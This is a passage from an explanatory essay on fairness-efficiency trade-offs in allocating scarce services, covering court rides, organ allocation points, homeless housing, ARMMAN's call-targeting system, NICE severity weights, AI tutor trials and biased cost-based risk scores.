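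The plan with the highest total benefit may also be politically infeasible. Bertsimas and colleagues describe proposals for managing air traffic that could have greatly reduced the cost of delays. Most remained unused, apparently because some airlines would have done worse than under the existing system. When the most efficient plan would not be adopted, the planner should compare the fair plan with the status quo instead.

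### Rides to court

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest attempt to measure this trade-off in a public service. It examines how the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, might allocate free rides to court among its clients. Some people miss court dates because they have no way to get there. In the United States, a judge will often issue an arrest warrant for someone who misses a date, and the person may then spend weeks in jail.

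The analysis used 22,283 cases from 2017 to 2019. A statistical model estimated each client's chance of appearing in court without a ride from the office, based on characteristics such as age, past appearances and distance to the courthouse. The analysis assumed a ride costs $5 a mile and everyone who gets one appears. The office would then give rides to the clients whose chance of appearing would rise most per dollar spent.

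With a budget of $80,000, this rule would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The exact difference depends on the assumption that everyone who gets a ride appears in court. Under that assumption, rides help most the people who are most likely to miss court, but Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that this may not be true.

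To reduce the disparity, they let the planner put a price on it. The planner maximises

(expected value of outcomes) − Σ λ_g · |spending per person in group g − spending per person overall|

where λ_g sets how much the planner dislikes a spending gap for group g. This is a *linear programme*, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are the chances that each type of client gets each kind of help, and both the expected value and the spending are sums of these chances multiplied by known numbers. The absolute value is not linear, but the planner can replace it with a new unknown, w_g, and require the gap to lie between −w_g and w_g. Since a larger w_g only lowers the objective, the best solution sets it equal to the size of the gap. A problem with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five kinds of help took one or two seconds to solve.

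Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then examined the trade-off in a simulated population with two equally large groups and enough rides for a third of the people. The two groups are equally likely to appear without a ride, but a ride increases that likelihood less for the target group. The percentages below follow from the formulas they used to generate this population.

| Rule | Share of target group given rides | Loss of extra appearances |
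|---|---|---|
| Maximise appearances | 10% | 0% |
| Mild preference for equal spending (λ = 0.01) | 22% | 2% |
| Equal rates, helping those who gain most in each group | 33% | 9% |
| Equal rates, by lottery | 33% | 43% |

The first steps towards equality reduce the average benefit only slightly, because the people who swap places near the cutoff gain almost the same amount from a ride. Each further step reduces it more. In the school example, however, every place that moves to group B loses the same four points, because students within a group are identical. The lottery gives up by far the most benefit, and most of that loss comes from ignoring who benefits within each group rather than from equality between groups.

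In the 2023 paper, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents due in court, where Black residents live farther away. A $10,000 budget for rides could produce 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides would reduce the extra appearances to 710, a loss of 2.7%.

In the 2021 study, the sample size that guarantees a nearly optimal rule is the same with or without the preference for equal spending. The planner can calculate the spending gap from who will get what, so only the effects of the rides have to be learned from a trial. The guarantee is an upper bound, so a sharper analysis might still show a difference. A preference for equal gains would not have this advantage, because gains must themselves be estimated. The rank-dependent objectives would not have it either, and their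 guarantees weaken as they put more weight on the worst off.

The office could also update its estimates after each court date and give more rides where they seem to work. In simulations with white and Vietnamese clients and a budget of $5 per person, one such method spent $3.36 less than average on each Vietnamese client when it was optimized only for court appearances. Adding a mild penalty on unequal spending reduced the shortfall to $2.21.

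### What people say they would give up

The right λ depends on how many appearances people are willing to give up for a more equal allocation. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans, chosen to match the census by sex, age and ethnicity, about this tradeoff. They described a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, explained that rides for Black residents would cost more, and showed several ways of dividing the rides, with the number of appearances each would produce.

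The vast majority of respondents chose to give up some appearances so that Black residents would get more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half the rides to go to Black residents, but opinions varied widely within each party. The sample was small and the choice was hypothetical. An even split is an obvious answer when the two groups are equally large, so the average may partly reflect a rule of thumb rather than a considered view about the trade-off.

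The respondents had no personal stake in the answer. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger and co-authors, 2023) reports five studies in which the 2,508 participants did have one. Each participant belonged to a group whose members had unequal starting positions, and chose whether an AI assistant should follow the principle of maximising the group's total or of giving priority to the worst off. Participants who did not know their own position chose priority for the worst off more often than those who did. They also stood by their choice more often later, when they knew their position and had a selfish reason to change it.

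Harsanyi thought that a rational person behind the veil would maximise the average. Many participants did not, and neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained why. Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than those who knew their position, which supports Rawls's idea that the veil draws attention to fairness. But a choice between two principles does not show how large a loss people would accept. Someone may prefer to help the worst off when the total falls by a tenth but not when it falls by half.

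### Setting a limit

Chen and Hooker argue that the people in greatest need should have some priority, "but not at unlimited cost". Their method gives priority to everyone within a set distance Δ of the lowest level. Δ is easier to discuss than an inequality parameter because the planner states it in the same units as the outcome, such as points on a test. Their method also takes account of everyone in this range, whereas Hooker and Williams's earlier version counted only the level of the very worst off.

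A planner could also limit the loss directly, but this can have odd effects. Suppose the school maximises Gini welfare and will give up at most 10% of the programme's benefit. It can then move no more than 12 places to group B. Gini welfare is below its starting level until group B has 18 places, so the school would leave all 50 with group A. With the logarithm, each place moved to group B raises welfare, so the school would move all 12.

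The acceptable loss may also depend on circumstances. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but under many emergency guidelines, they should save as many lives as possible when resources run short. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) models this change.

A rule that maximises the average when welfare is low and uses maximin when it is high can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital with a crisis threshold of 40% survival has one ventilator and two patients, with survival chances of 10% and 50%, and the ventilator would double either chance. If the hospital declares a crisis and treats the stronger patient, average survival is 55%, which is too high to count as a crisis. If it declares normal times and treats the weaker patient, the lowest chance is 20%, which is low enough to count as one.

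Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining welfare v in terms of itself. In their simplest version,

v = (1 − v) · (average survival) + v · (lowest survival)

As v rises, the worst-off patients get more weight. For any allocation, the only value of v that satisfies the equation is the average divided by (1 + average − lowest).

Now suppose there are many patients of the same two kinds, and ventilators for half of them.

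| Share of weaker patients | Average survival, stronger first | Average survival, weaker first | Share of the ventilators' benefit lost | Higher v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 67% | 16% | Weaker first |
| 30% | 63% | 51% | 48% | Stronger first |

In both rows, treating weaker patients first raises the lowest survival chance from 10% to 20%. When there are more weaker patients, achieving the same improvement takes more ventilators and leads to more deaths. Once their share passes about 19%, the best policy is to treat stronger patients first. If there are too few ventilators for all the weaker patients, at least one patient's survival chance stays at 10% whatever the hospital does, so it should always treat the stronger patients first.

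Much of this would also happen under a fixed objective. A planner who always put a weight of 0.43 on the lowest chance and 0.57 on the average would also switch at about 19%, simply because fairness requires giving up more average benefit. The new objective also responds to supply, so its switching point moves from 16% to 20% as the number of ventilators rises from 30 to 60 per hundred patients, while the fixed weights would leave it at 19%.

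Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite pattern, in which people care more about the worst off when times are bad. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia funded scholarships for its poorest students. In 2021, a US law barred states from cutting per-pupil funding faster in high-poverty schools than in the rest of the district. The same mathematics can represent either pattern, so a planner needs some other basis for deciding whether to give the worst off more or less priority in a crisis.

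## What have real allocation systems chosen?

The network that allocates donated kidneys in the United States came close to adopting a rule based on average benefit. It spent years developing a score based on life-years gained, faced strong objections about age, and in 2014 introduced a system that kept only part of the idea. Other public bodies have made similar compromises in allocating lungs, housing and health spending.

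### Life-years from a kidney

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US rules for allocating organs from deceased donors. According to an OPTN timeline, its board ordered a review of kidney allocation in 2003 and told the reviewers a year later to examine lifetime survival benefit. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that ran the network, published the resulting ideas in 2008.

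UNOS (2008) based its proposed score on *life years from transplant* (LYFT), which is how much longer a patient could expect to live with a particular kidney than on dialysis. LYFT is therefore a conditional treatment effect, measured in years. The score also gave credit for time already spent on dialysis, which UNOS described as "the essential element of justice", and accounted for the kidney's quality.

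Younger patients usually have more years to gain, so LYFT would have given fewer kidneys to older patients. Slides from UNOS (2012) compare simulations of several rules.

| Rule | Gain in life-years | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
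| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

Whether this is unfair to older patients depends on whether the planner compares patients' whole lives or how ill they are today. A 30-year-old with kidney failure has had fewer years of life than a 65-year-old, so a planner who gives priority to people with the shortest whole lives would also favour the younger patient. But if the two are equally ill today, the older patient can argue that they have equal claims to treatment.

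*Moving kidney allocation forward*, in which Freeman, Matas and colleagues gave the transplant surgeons' society's perspective, reported no clear agreement among surgeons on how much LYFT should count in allocation. By 2011 UNOS had a compromise in which the best 20% of kidneys would go to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival after a transplant, and the rest would go preferentially to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The MDedge editorial *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal* called this much better than LYFT but objected that it still moved transplants from older patients to younger ones. US law restricts age distinctions in federally funded programmes, and the network dropped age matching the same year.

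The system that took effect in December 2014 kept longevity matching. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adult candidates with the longest expected survival after a transplant. Waiting time largely determines the order within each group, with extra points for patients who are hard to match. Waiting time counts from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor refers the patient for a transplant years later.

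In the UNOS simulations, longevity matching achieved about a third of LYFT's gain in life-years. Part of the loss comes from ranking patients by expected survival with a transplant rather than by how much longer a transplant would help them live. A patient who would live a long time on dialysis can rank highly and still gain little. *The Kidney Allocation System* (2013) describes almost ten years of committee work behind the design.

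In *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (2013), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis tested whether the network could have gained more life-years without giving up fairness. They found the assignment of kidneys to patients that would have produced the most life-years while meeting fairness constraints, such as a minimum share of transplants for an age group. They then used the constraints' Lagrange multipliers to adjust each patient's gain in life-years up or down, and fitted a simple points formula to the adjusted gains.

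In simulation, their formula produced 8% more life-years from transplants than a system US policy makers had recently proposed, while using the same criteria and meeting the same fairness constraints. Some of the benefit lost under a fair system may therefore be due to badly chosen points. The network later tried a similar approach. OPTN (2025) explains that its kidney committee used analysis by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to choose several optimised policies for further modelling. But the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, ordered a pause in this work, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026).

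### Points for lungs

Lung allocation adopted a points system earlier. From 2005, the US system ranked patients by their expected survival in the year after a transplant minus twice their expected survival over a year without one. The simple difference between the two is the benefit of treatment, and doubling the second gave extra priority to patients likely to die soonest without a transplant.

The *Composite Allocation Score* replaced this formula in March 2023. When a lung becomes available, a computer calculates each candidate's points for it, and the candidate with the highest total gets the first offer. The table gives the maximum points for each attribute, as listed in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

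| Attribute | 2023 weight | Current weight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected five-year survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Hard to match because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Once donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Short distance between donor and recipient hospitals | 10 | 15 |

Only some of these attributes concern outcomes. Former donors get points for having donated, which no objective based on final outcomes alone would reward. Candidates whose blood type limits them to fewer of the available lungs get points to bring their chances closer to everyone else's.

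The current weights came from a dispute about compliance. In October 2025, HRSA reported that more organs were going to patients out of the official order, and linked the rise to the 2023 score. In November the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on distance to 15 points and shrink all the others in proportion. The change was meant to reduce travel and so make the official order easier to follow. The medical attributes kept their weights relative to each other but lost weight relative to distance, whose maximum rose from 40% to 64% of the maximum for urgency.

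The minutes from OPTN (2025) show that the case for urgency was weak. Out-of-order allocation had already fallen close to its earlier level, and the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score. Its members still voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that a 15-point weight and a revised distance scale would be the most responsible approach if the board had to act. In their modelling, which they had to do quickly, weights above 15 were associated with more deaths on the waiting list. The change particularly affected short candidates.

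OPTN says the new weights are now in effect, and a public comment to OPTN dates the change to 7 May 2026. The weights expire after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects that the change takes points from candidates who are biologically hard to match. Respiratory Therapy reports that researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the change and found that it would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates and that people with blood type O would lose more priority.

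The 2023 score seems to have worked reasonably well. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early studies found higher transplant rates and fewer waiting-list deaths. Other changes in transplant medicine may account for some of that improvement.

### Housing in Los Angeles

The kidney and lung rules use statistical predictions, but committees set the points. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023), by Phebe Vayanos, Eric Rice and co-authors, describes an attempt to learn the whole allocation from data, for housing support in Los Angeles. The city has short-term help with rent, called rapid rehousing, and *permanent supportive housing*, which combines long-term housing with services. Permanent housing may be in a particular building or anywhere the tenant can find a suitable home. There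 is far too little of each kind of support for everyone who needs it.

The objective is to maximise the number of people who stay out of homelessness for two years, within the supply of each kind of housing. The method gives each resource a number for the benefit someone else could have had from it. It then puts each person on the waiting list for the option with the highest estimated chance of success minus that number.

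For example, suppose the policy subtracts 5 percentage points from a person's chance of success with rapid rehousing and 20 from their chance with permanent housing. One person has a 50% chance of success without help, 58% with rapid rehousing and 80% with permanent housing. The adjusted values are 50, 53 and 60, so this person waits for permanent housing. Another has chances of 60%, 75% and 82%. The adjusted values are 60, 70 and 62, so this person waits for rapid rehousing, although permanent housing would help them more. Each list is first come, first served as housing becomes available.

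With a single resource, this is the cutoff rule from the school example. Fairness constraints add group-specific adjustments to the prices, and the study tested constraints that equalise either allocation or outcomes across racial groups. On past records, the unconstrained policy improved the rate of exit from homelessness by 1.9%, and the policies with fairness constraints kept almost all of that improvement.

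The small gain from choosing recipients carefully helps to explain the low price of fairness, because a constraint on that choice has little to take away. The outcome data are also incomplete. They come from the local information system for homeless services, which does not track returns to homelessness directly, so researchers have to infer them. Someone who became homeless again but did not use services could be counted as a success.

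An earlier paper, *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (2022), used a simpler rule that sorts people into queues and decides which kinds of housing serve each queue. In tests on US data, waiting times were as short as under first-come, first-served allocation, while the rate of exit from homelessness was 7% higher for Black people and 15% higher for people under 17. The rate also rose for the population as a whole. Both papers tested their policies on past data and did not use them to house anyone.

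### Calls to mothers in India

A learned policy for allocating health workers' calls in India has gone much further. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of them live below the international poverty line. Many stop listening, so health workers phone some of them to encourage them to continue and to solve practical problems. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that 200,000 mothers are enrolled at any one time and that there are enough staff for 1,000 calls a week.

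*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that chooses which mothers to call. It counts a mother as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The system is designed to maximize the total number of engaged weeks across all mothers, with later weeks counting for somewhat less, within a limit on the number of calls each week.

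A mother's engagement can change whether or not anyone calls her, which makes this a *restless bandit* problem. The exact solution is generally too hard to compute, so SAHELI treats each mother separately and calculates a *Whittle index* for her. If the planner received a reward for not calling a mother this week, her index would be the smallest reward that made not calling her as good as calling. Health workers phone the mothers with the highest indices, because a call is expected to improve their future listening the most.

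ARMMAN and its partners tested the approach in a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that staff called an average of 225 mothers a week from the system's list. This reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls (p = 0.044). Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by only 5%, which was indistinguishable from no effect. The difference between the system's list and rotation was less certain (p = 0.098), so the trial gives suggestive evidence that choosing the right mothers matters.

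A later trial divided 9,000 mothers equally into three groups. One group received no calls, and staff made 300 calls a week to each of the other two for six weeks. The original method predicted each mother's behaviour as accurately as possible and then calculated the indices. The newer method trained the prediction model directly to produce call lists that would increase engagement. The newer method prevented 31% of the loss of engagement, or about one extra engaged week for every three calls. The original prevented 10%, or about one extra week for every ten calls. The original method's effect was much smaller than in the first trial, even though staff called a larger share of the mothers, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is hard to predict.

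Listening to the calls is useful only if it improves health, so Verma and colleagues surveyed mothers three months after their due date, completing 1,554 interviews. Of the mothers who received calls, 30.6% were still taking calcium, compared with 24.4% of similar mothers who did not receive them. For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4%, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. These results support making the calls, but because the comparison group received none, they cannot establish that SAHELI chose better recipients than a lottery would have.

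SAHELI has been in use since April 2022 and has reached more than 350,000 mothers. Its deployed objective gives each week of engagement the same weight for every mother. Researchers have developed fairer versions, mainly in simulations.

*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) uses an algorithm to work out which rewards would produce the pattern of calls that ARMMAN wants. One version gives more weight to mothers with low education, low income or no phone of their own, because ARMMAN has found that these characteristics predict worse health outcomes. In a what-if analysis of 2,127 mothers in Mumbai, this moved calls to higher-risk mothers, who listened more, while lower-risk mothers listened less. ARMMAN thought the higher-risk mothers had more to gain, so part of the case for the change is that the original objective measured the wrong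 benefit.

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) instead applies maximin and Nash welfare to groups' outcomes. In simulations, these objectives made results much more equal without drastically reducing the total benefit. Other researchers guarantee every person a minimum chance of receiving help. With ARMMAN's numbers of mothers and calls, an equal lottery would give each mother a 0.5% chance of a call each week, so guaranteeing everyone half that chance would use half the calls.

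*Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) uses a weaker condition, which forbids a policy from giving one person a higher chance of help than another if helping the second would bring a larger long-run benefit. This protects people from arbitrary neglect, but it gives no priority to a mother who would gain little from a call, however badly off she is.

### Official weights

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the health service in England should pay for. It measures benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health. Since 2022 it has multiplied QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for patients with severe conditions.

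NICE defines severity by how much future health patients lose under current care, compared with people of the same age and sex. University of Sheffield's *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* explains that NICE measures this loss both in QALYs and as a proportion of expected future health. According to OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, the 1.2 multiplier on QALY gains applies to losses of 12 to 18 QALYs or 85% to 95%. The multiplier for larger losses is 1.7.

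Using both measures lets both young and old patients qualify. Patients who would normally expect 20 QALYs but now expect 7 lose 13, which earns a multiplier of 1.2 although the loss is only 65%. Older patients who would normally expect 4 QALYs but now expect 0.5 also qualify, because they lose 87.5%. Because the multiplier changes in steps, the first group would lose it if a better standard treatment raised their expectation to 8.5 QALYs, and each QALY gained from the next drug would then count for a sixth less.

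NICE designed the multipliers to cost no more than the end-of-life weighting they replaced. An official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Treatments* says this ensures that priority for severe conditions "does not reduce health benefits for other patients". That is true only compared with the old policy. NICE raised its standard threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY from April 2026, so with the top multiplier it can pay up to £59,500 for an unweighted QALY. Giving priority to severe illness means accepting that the same money could buy more health elsewhere.

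The multipliers of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 remain in force. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) recommended no change but called for more research on public preferences. NICE has since recommended investigating whether the multipliers match what people value.

Income weights have a different justification. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, lets analysts weight a group's costs and benefits by

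(national median income / group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for household size. If a group's income is half the national median, £1,000 counts as about £2,460. If it is twice the median, £1,000 counts as about £406. The reason is utilitarian: the 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as income rises. In its guidance on discounting future benefits, HM Treasury uses 1.0 for what is essentially the same quantity, which would lower the first figure to £2,000. Analysts who apply the weights must also present the unweighted results, so a minister can see whether the weights changed the ranking.

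The United States briefly allowed similar weights. Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyse proposed regulations, and its November 2023 version let them use income weights (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). That version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025. The government withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

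### Weights or reserved shares

None of these institutions adopted Gini welfare or maximin for its official rule. Their points and weights apply to one person or group at a time, so an official can explain a patient's score without describing everyone else's outcome. This also makes the values easy to change. The lung board, for example, moved five points to distance in a single vote.

Whether a system uses a weight or a reserved share can matter as much as how large that weight or share is. In the school, group B comes first only if its gains are weighted more than five-thirds as heavily as group A's. NICE's multiplier of 1.2 would therefore leave all 50 places with group A, while 1.7 would give group B 40 of them. No multiplier reliably produces an allocation in between. If the school instead reserved 20 places for group B, as the kidney system reserves its first offers of the best kidneys,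 group B would get exactly 20.

A reserved share also limits the damage from a mistaken estimate. If group B's true gain were only 1 point, the multiplier of 1.7 based on the wrong estimate would reduce the school's total gain by 360 points, while the reserved share would reduce it by 180. But under the reserved share, 20 places would still go to group B after the school discovered its mistake, whereas under the multiplier all the places would return to group A.

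## Do the same objectives work for AI systems that allocate services?

AI tutors are a good test case because researchers published three large randomised trials of them in 2026. A system that allocates AI tutors has to estimate how much they help each type of person, measure outcomes in the same way for everyone and serve the interests of the people it decides about. It also has to account for effects on other people and changes in behaviour. There is little to allocate unless something is scarce.

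### Three trials of AI tutors

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the trial randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Google's AI tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs at a shared device. After adjustment for starting scores, students in these classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on the final test than students in the others (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49), roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

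*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied students in 18 Tennessee middle schools who were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions. It randomly assigned one or two grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which often included software without an AI tutor. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan Academy practice without the AI tutor seems to produce similar gains, so the tutor may have added little.

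*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in the online course system by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, a less certain result (p < 0.10). The estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their families to go to university.

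Other results point the other way. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts this trial with another study by the same researcher, which suggested that a little AI-supported practice might help struggling middle-school students. "AI tutoring" clearly covers different treatments, so a planner cannot infer one tutor's effect from a trial of another.

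### What each objective would recommend

In Sierra Leone, students who started with higher scores gained more. Google's estimate of the effect is

τ(b) = 0.250 + 0.195 · b

where b is a student's starting score in SDs above the average. A student one SD above average gains 0.445 SD, an average student 0.250 and a student one SD below average 0.055. The last figure is small compared with its uncertainty (the standard error for an average student is already 0.11), so the weaker students may have gained nothing.

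Suppose a school has equal numbers of these three types of student and places for a third of all the students. The table shows what would happen under each objective if the estimates were exact.

| Objective | Who gets the places | Average gain across the school | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Stronger students | 0.148 SD | 0% |
| Prioritarian, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 from weakest to strongest | Average students | 0.083 SD | 44% |
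| Equal treatment rates | A third of each type | 0.083 SD | 44% |
| Equal average gains | 74% of weaker, 16% of average and 9% of stronger students | 0.041 SD | 72% |
| Maximin | Weaker students | 0.018 SD | 88% |

The prioritarian row uses explicit weights instead of a logarithm because the test scale is centred near zero, so many students have negative scores, which have no logarithm. Moderate weights favour average students. To put weaker students first, the planner must count their gains more than 4.5 times as heavily as those of average students and about eight times as heavily as those of stronger students.

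Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies fully here, because maximin gives up most of the benefit for a gain that may not exist. The obvious response is to look for something that helps weaker students more, which Google says it wants to do. It suspects that the main barriers are motivation, reading and digital skills.

If there were places for everyone, a planner using the mean, prioritarian or maximin objective would give every student the tutor. But two students in the same school and grade who start two SDs apart would be expected to finish 0.76 SD apart with the tutor, compared with 0.37 SD without it. A planner who wanted to prevent this wider gap would have to withhold the tutor from stronger students, which is levelling down.

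Splitting the same data by grade shows how equal treatment could do harm. The estimated effect was −0.08 SD in grade 7 and +0.35 SD in grade 8. If these estimates are right, the mean-maximising rule would exclude grade 7, and a rule requiring equal treatment rates would either harm grade 7 or deny grade 8 a useful service. But the trial included only 16 grade 7 classrooms, so the evidence for excluding the whole grade is weak.

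The Tennessee results are easier to act on. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in benefit by starting score, though they could rule out only large differences. If everyone gains the same amount, giving weaker students priority does not lower the mean outcome. Under any objective that counts outcomes, nobody would get the university tutor, whereas equal treatment rates would also allow giving it to everybody.

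The trials provide much less evidence on how to choose individual students. In Sierra Leone whole classrooms used the tutor, so nobody knows how a weaker student would do if stronger classmates went without it. The tutor also came with devices and structured pair work, so its separate effect is unknown. A planner cannot add up the results either, because an SD on a mathematics test is a different amount of learning from an SD in course grades.

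### High risk and high benefit

Many organisations allocate services without estimating their effects. They predict who is likely to have a bad outcome and help the people with the highest predicted risk. *Decision-Centric Fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of companies that make special offers to customers who seem likely to leave. But some of these customers will leave whatever the company offers.

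Legal help can have the same problem. Suppose a charity has one lawyer, who can help only one of two tenants facing eviction. The lawyer would raise the first tenant's chance of keeping their home from 5% to 10%, and the second's from 40% to 70%. A system that ranks tenants by risk would help the first tenant, for a gain of 5 percentage points. Under the mean objective, the lawyer goes to the second tenant, whose chance rises by 30 points.

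A prioritarian might still agree with the risk ranking. If the charity maximises the average logarithm of each tenant's chance, the first tenant gets priority, because their chance doubles while the second tenant's rises by only three-quarters. But if the lawyer made no difference to the first tenant's case, no objective based on outcomes would justify sending the lawyer there, even though the risk score would be the same.

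A risk score therefore works worst for the mean objective, which depends only on effects. Prioritarian objectives depend on both the effect and the starting level, and a risk score estimates only the starting level. It works best for maximin, as long as the service helps the worst off at all. In Sierra Leone, a system that picked the students most likely to fail would have picked the ones who gained least.

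Treatment parity requires no information about treatment effects, so it is easy to impose even on a bad ranking. De Vos and colleagues train a model so that two groups' risk scores have similar distributions, but only above the lowest score at which the organisation might act. This avoids distorting predictions that nobody will use and keeps selection rates similar if the budget changes, but it does not direct help to the people who would benefit.

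The solution is to estimate effects, ideally from a trial. An organisation that cannot run a separate trial can allocate some of its places by lottery and compare the people who get them with those who don't. The lottery somewhat reduces the benefit now, but it also shows whether the effects change as the service changes.

### When cost stands in for need

A system can also predict the wrong outcome accurately. The best-known case is a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The tool predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that patients who cost more need more care (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*).

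Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, among patients whose scores were at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Holding Black and white patients to the same threshold of illness would have raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

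The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced this measure of bias by 84%. Removing race from the data would not have helped, because the original tool did not use it. In 2019, New York's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, asking it to either show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule barring providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through such tools.

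Errors like this especially harm objectives that compare people's levels. Suppose the school from the earlier sections overstated every group B score by 45 points, with and without tutoring. The mean-maximising rule would not change, but group B would appear to be ahead, so maximin would give all 50 places to group A. Gini welfare and the logarithm would also treat the wrong people as worse off, and a planner who wanted equal final scores would try to help group A catch up when group B was actually behind.

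Errors in measuring gains also make it harder to maximize the mean gain. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school students practised mathematics with or without AI support. Those with support attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately. A system that measured gains by questions attempted would withhold the support, while one that measured them by accuracy would offer it. The school cares about what students can do later without help, which neither measure records.

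To find such errors, an auditor can take people from different groups with the same score and compare them on a better measure. Collecting that measure for everyone may be too expensive, but a sample can often show whether the score means the same thing in both groups. If it doesn't, the organisation needs the system to predict a different outcome. Equalising selection rates would hide the error without correcting it, and within each group the system would still favour people who cost more over people who are sicker.

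### Whose benefit counts

The tool's errors benefited nobody in particular, but an organisation may also have good reason to optimise something other than its users' welfare. For example, a company that sells tutoring by the hour earns more when students use it more. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. Measuring only the problems solved would have made this version look successful. A version that gave guidance instead of answers avoided the harm.

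*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives three parties separate utility functions. The decision maker, such as a bank, has a utility based on profit. For the decision subjects, such as loan applicants, U_s is the average utility in group s. A social planner scores these group averages using a principle of justice. An egalitarian planner minimises the sum of the gaps |U_s − U_t| between groups, and a Rawlsian planner maximises the lowest U_s.

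They then calculate the frontier between the decision maker's utility and the planner's score, which shows how much of one must be given up to gain more of the other, so that everyone can see the trade-off before choosing a compromise. Suppose a company runs the school's tutoring programme and earns $50 from each group A student and $40 from each group B student. It earns $2,500 if group A fills all the places and $2,100 if group B gets priority. The frontier would show a Rawlsian planner that raising group B's average from 40 to 46 would cost the company 16% of its revenue.

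Using data on German loan applicants, Gupta and colleagues found that the utility a bank gives up depends heavily on which principle it follows. A bank that used a separate rule for each group could satisfy the Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of its maximum utility, but eliminating the gap between groups left it with less than 75%. Rules that balanced accurate predictions against equal treatment of creditworthy applicants often gave poor compromises when the researchers measured what people gained and lost.

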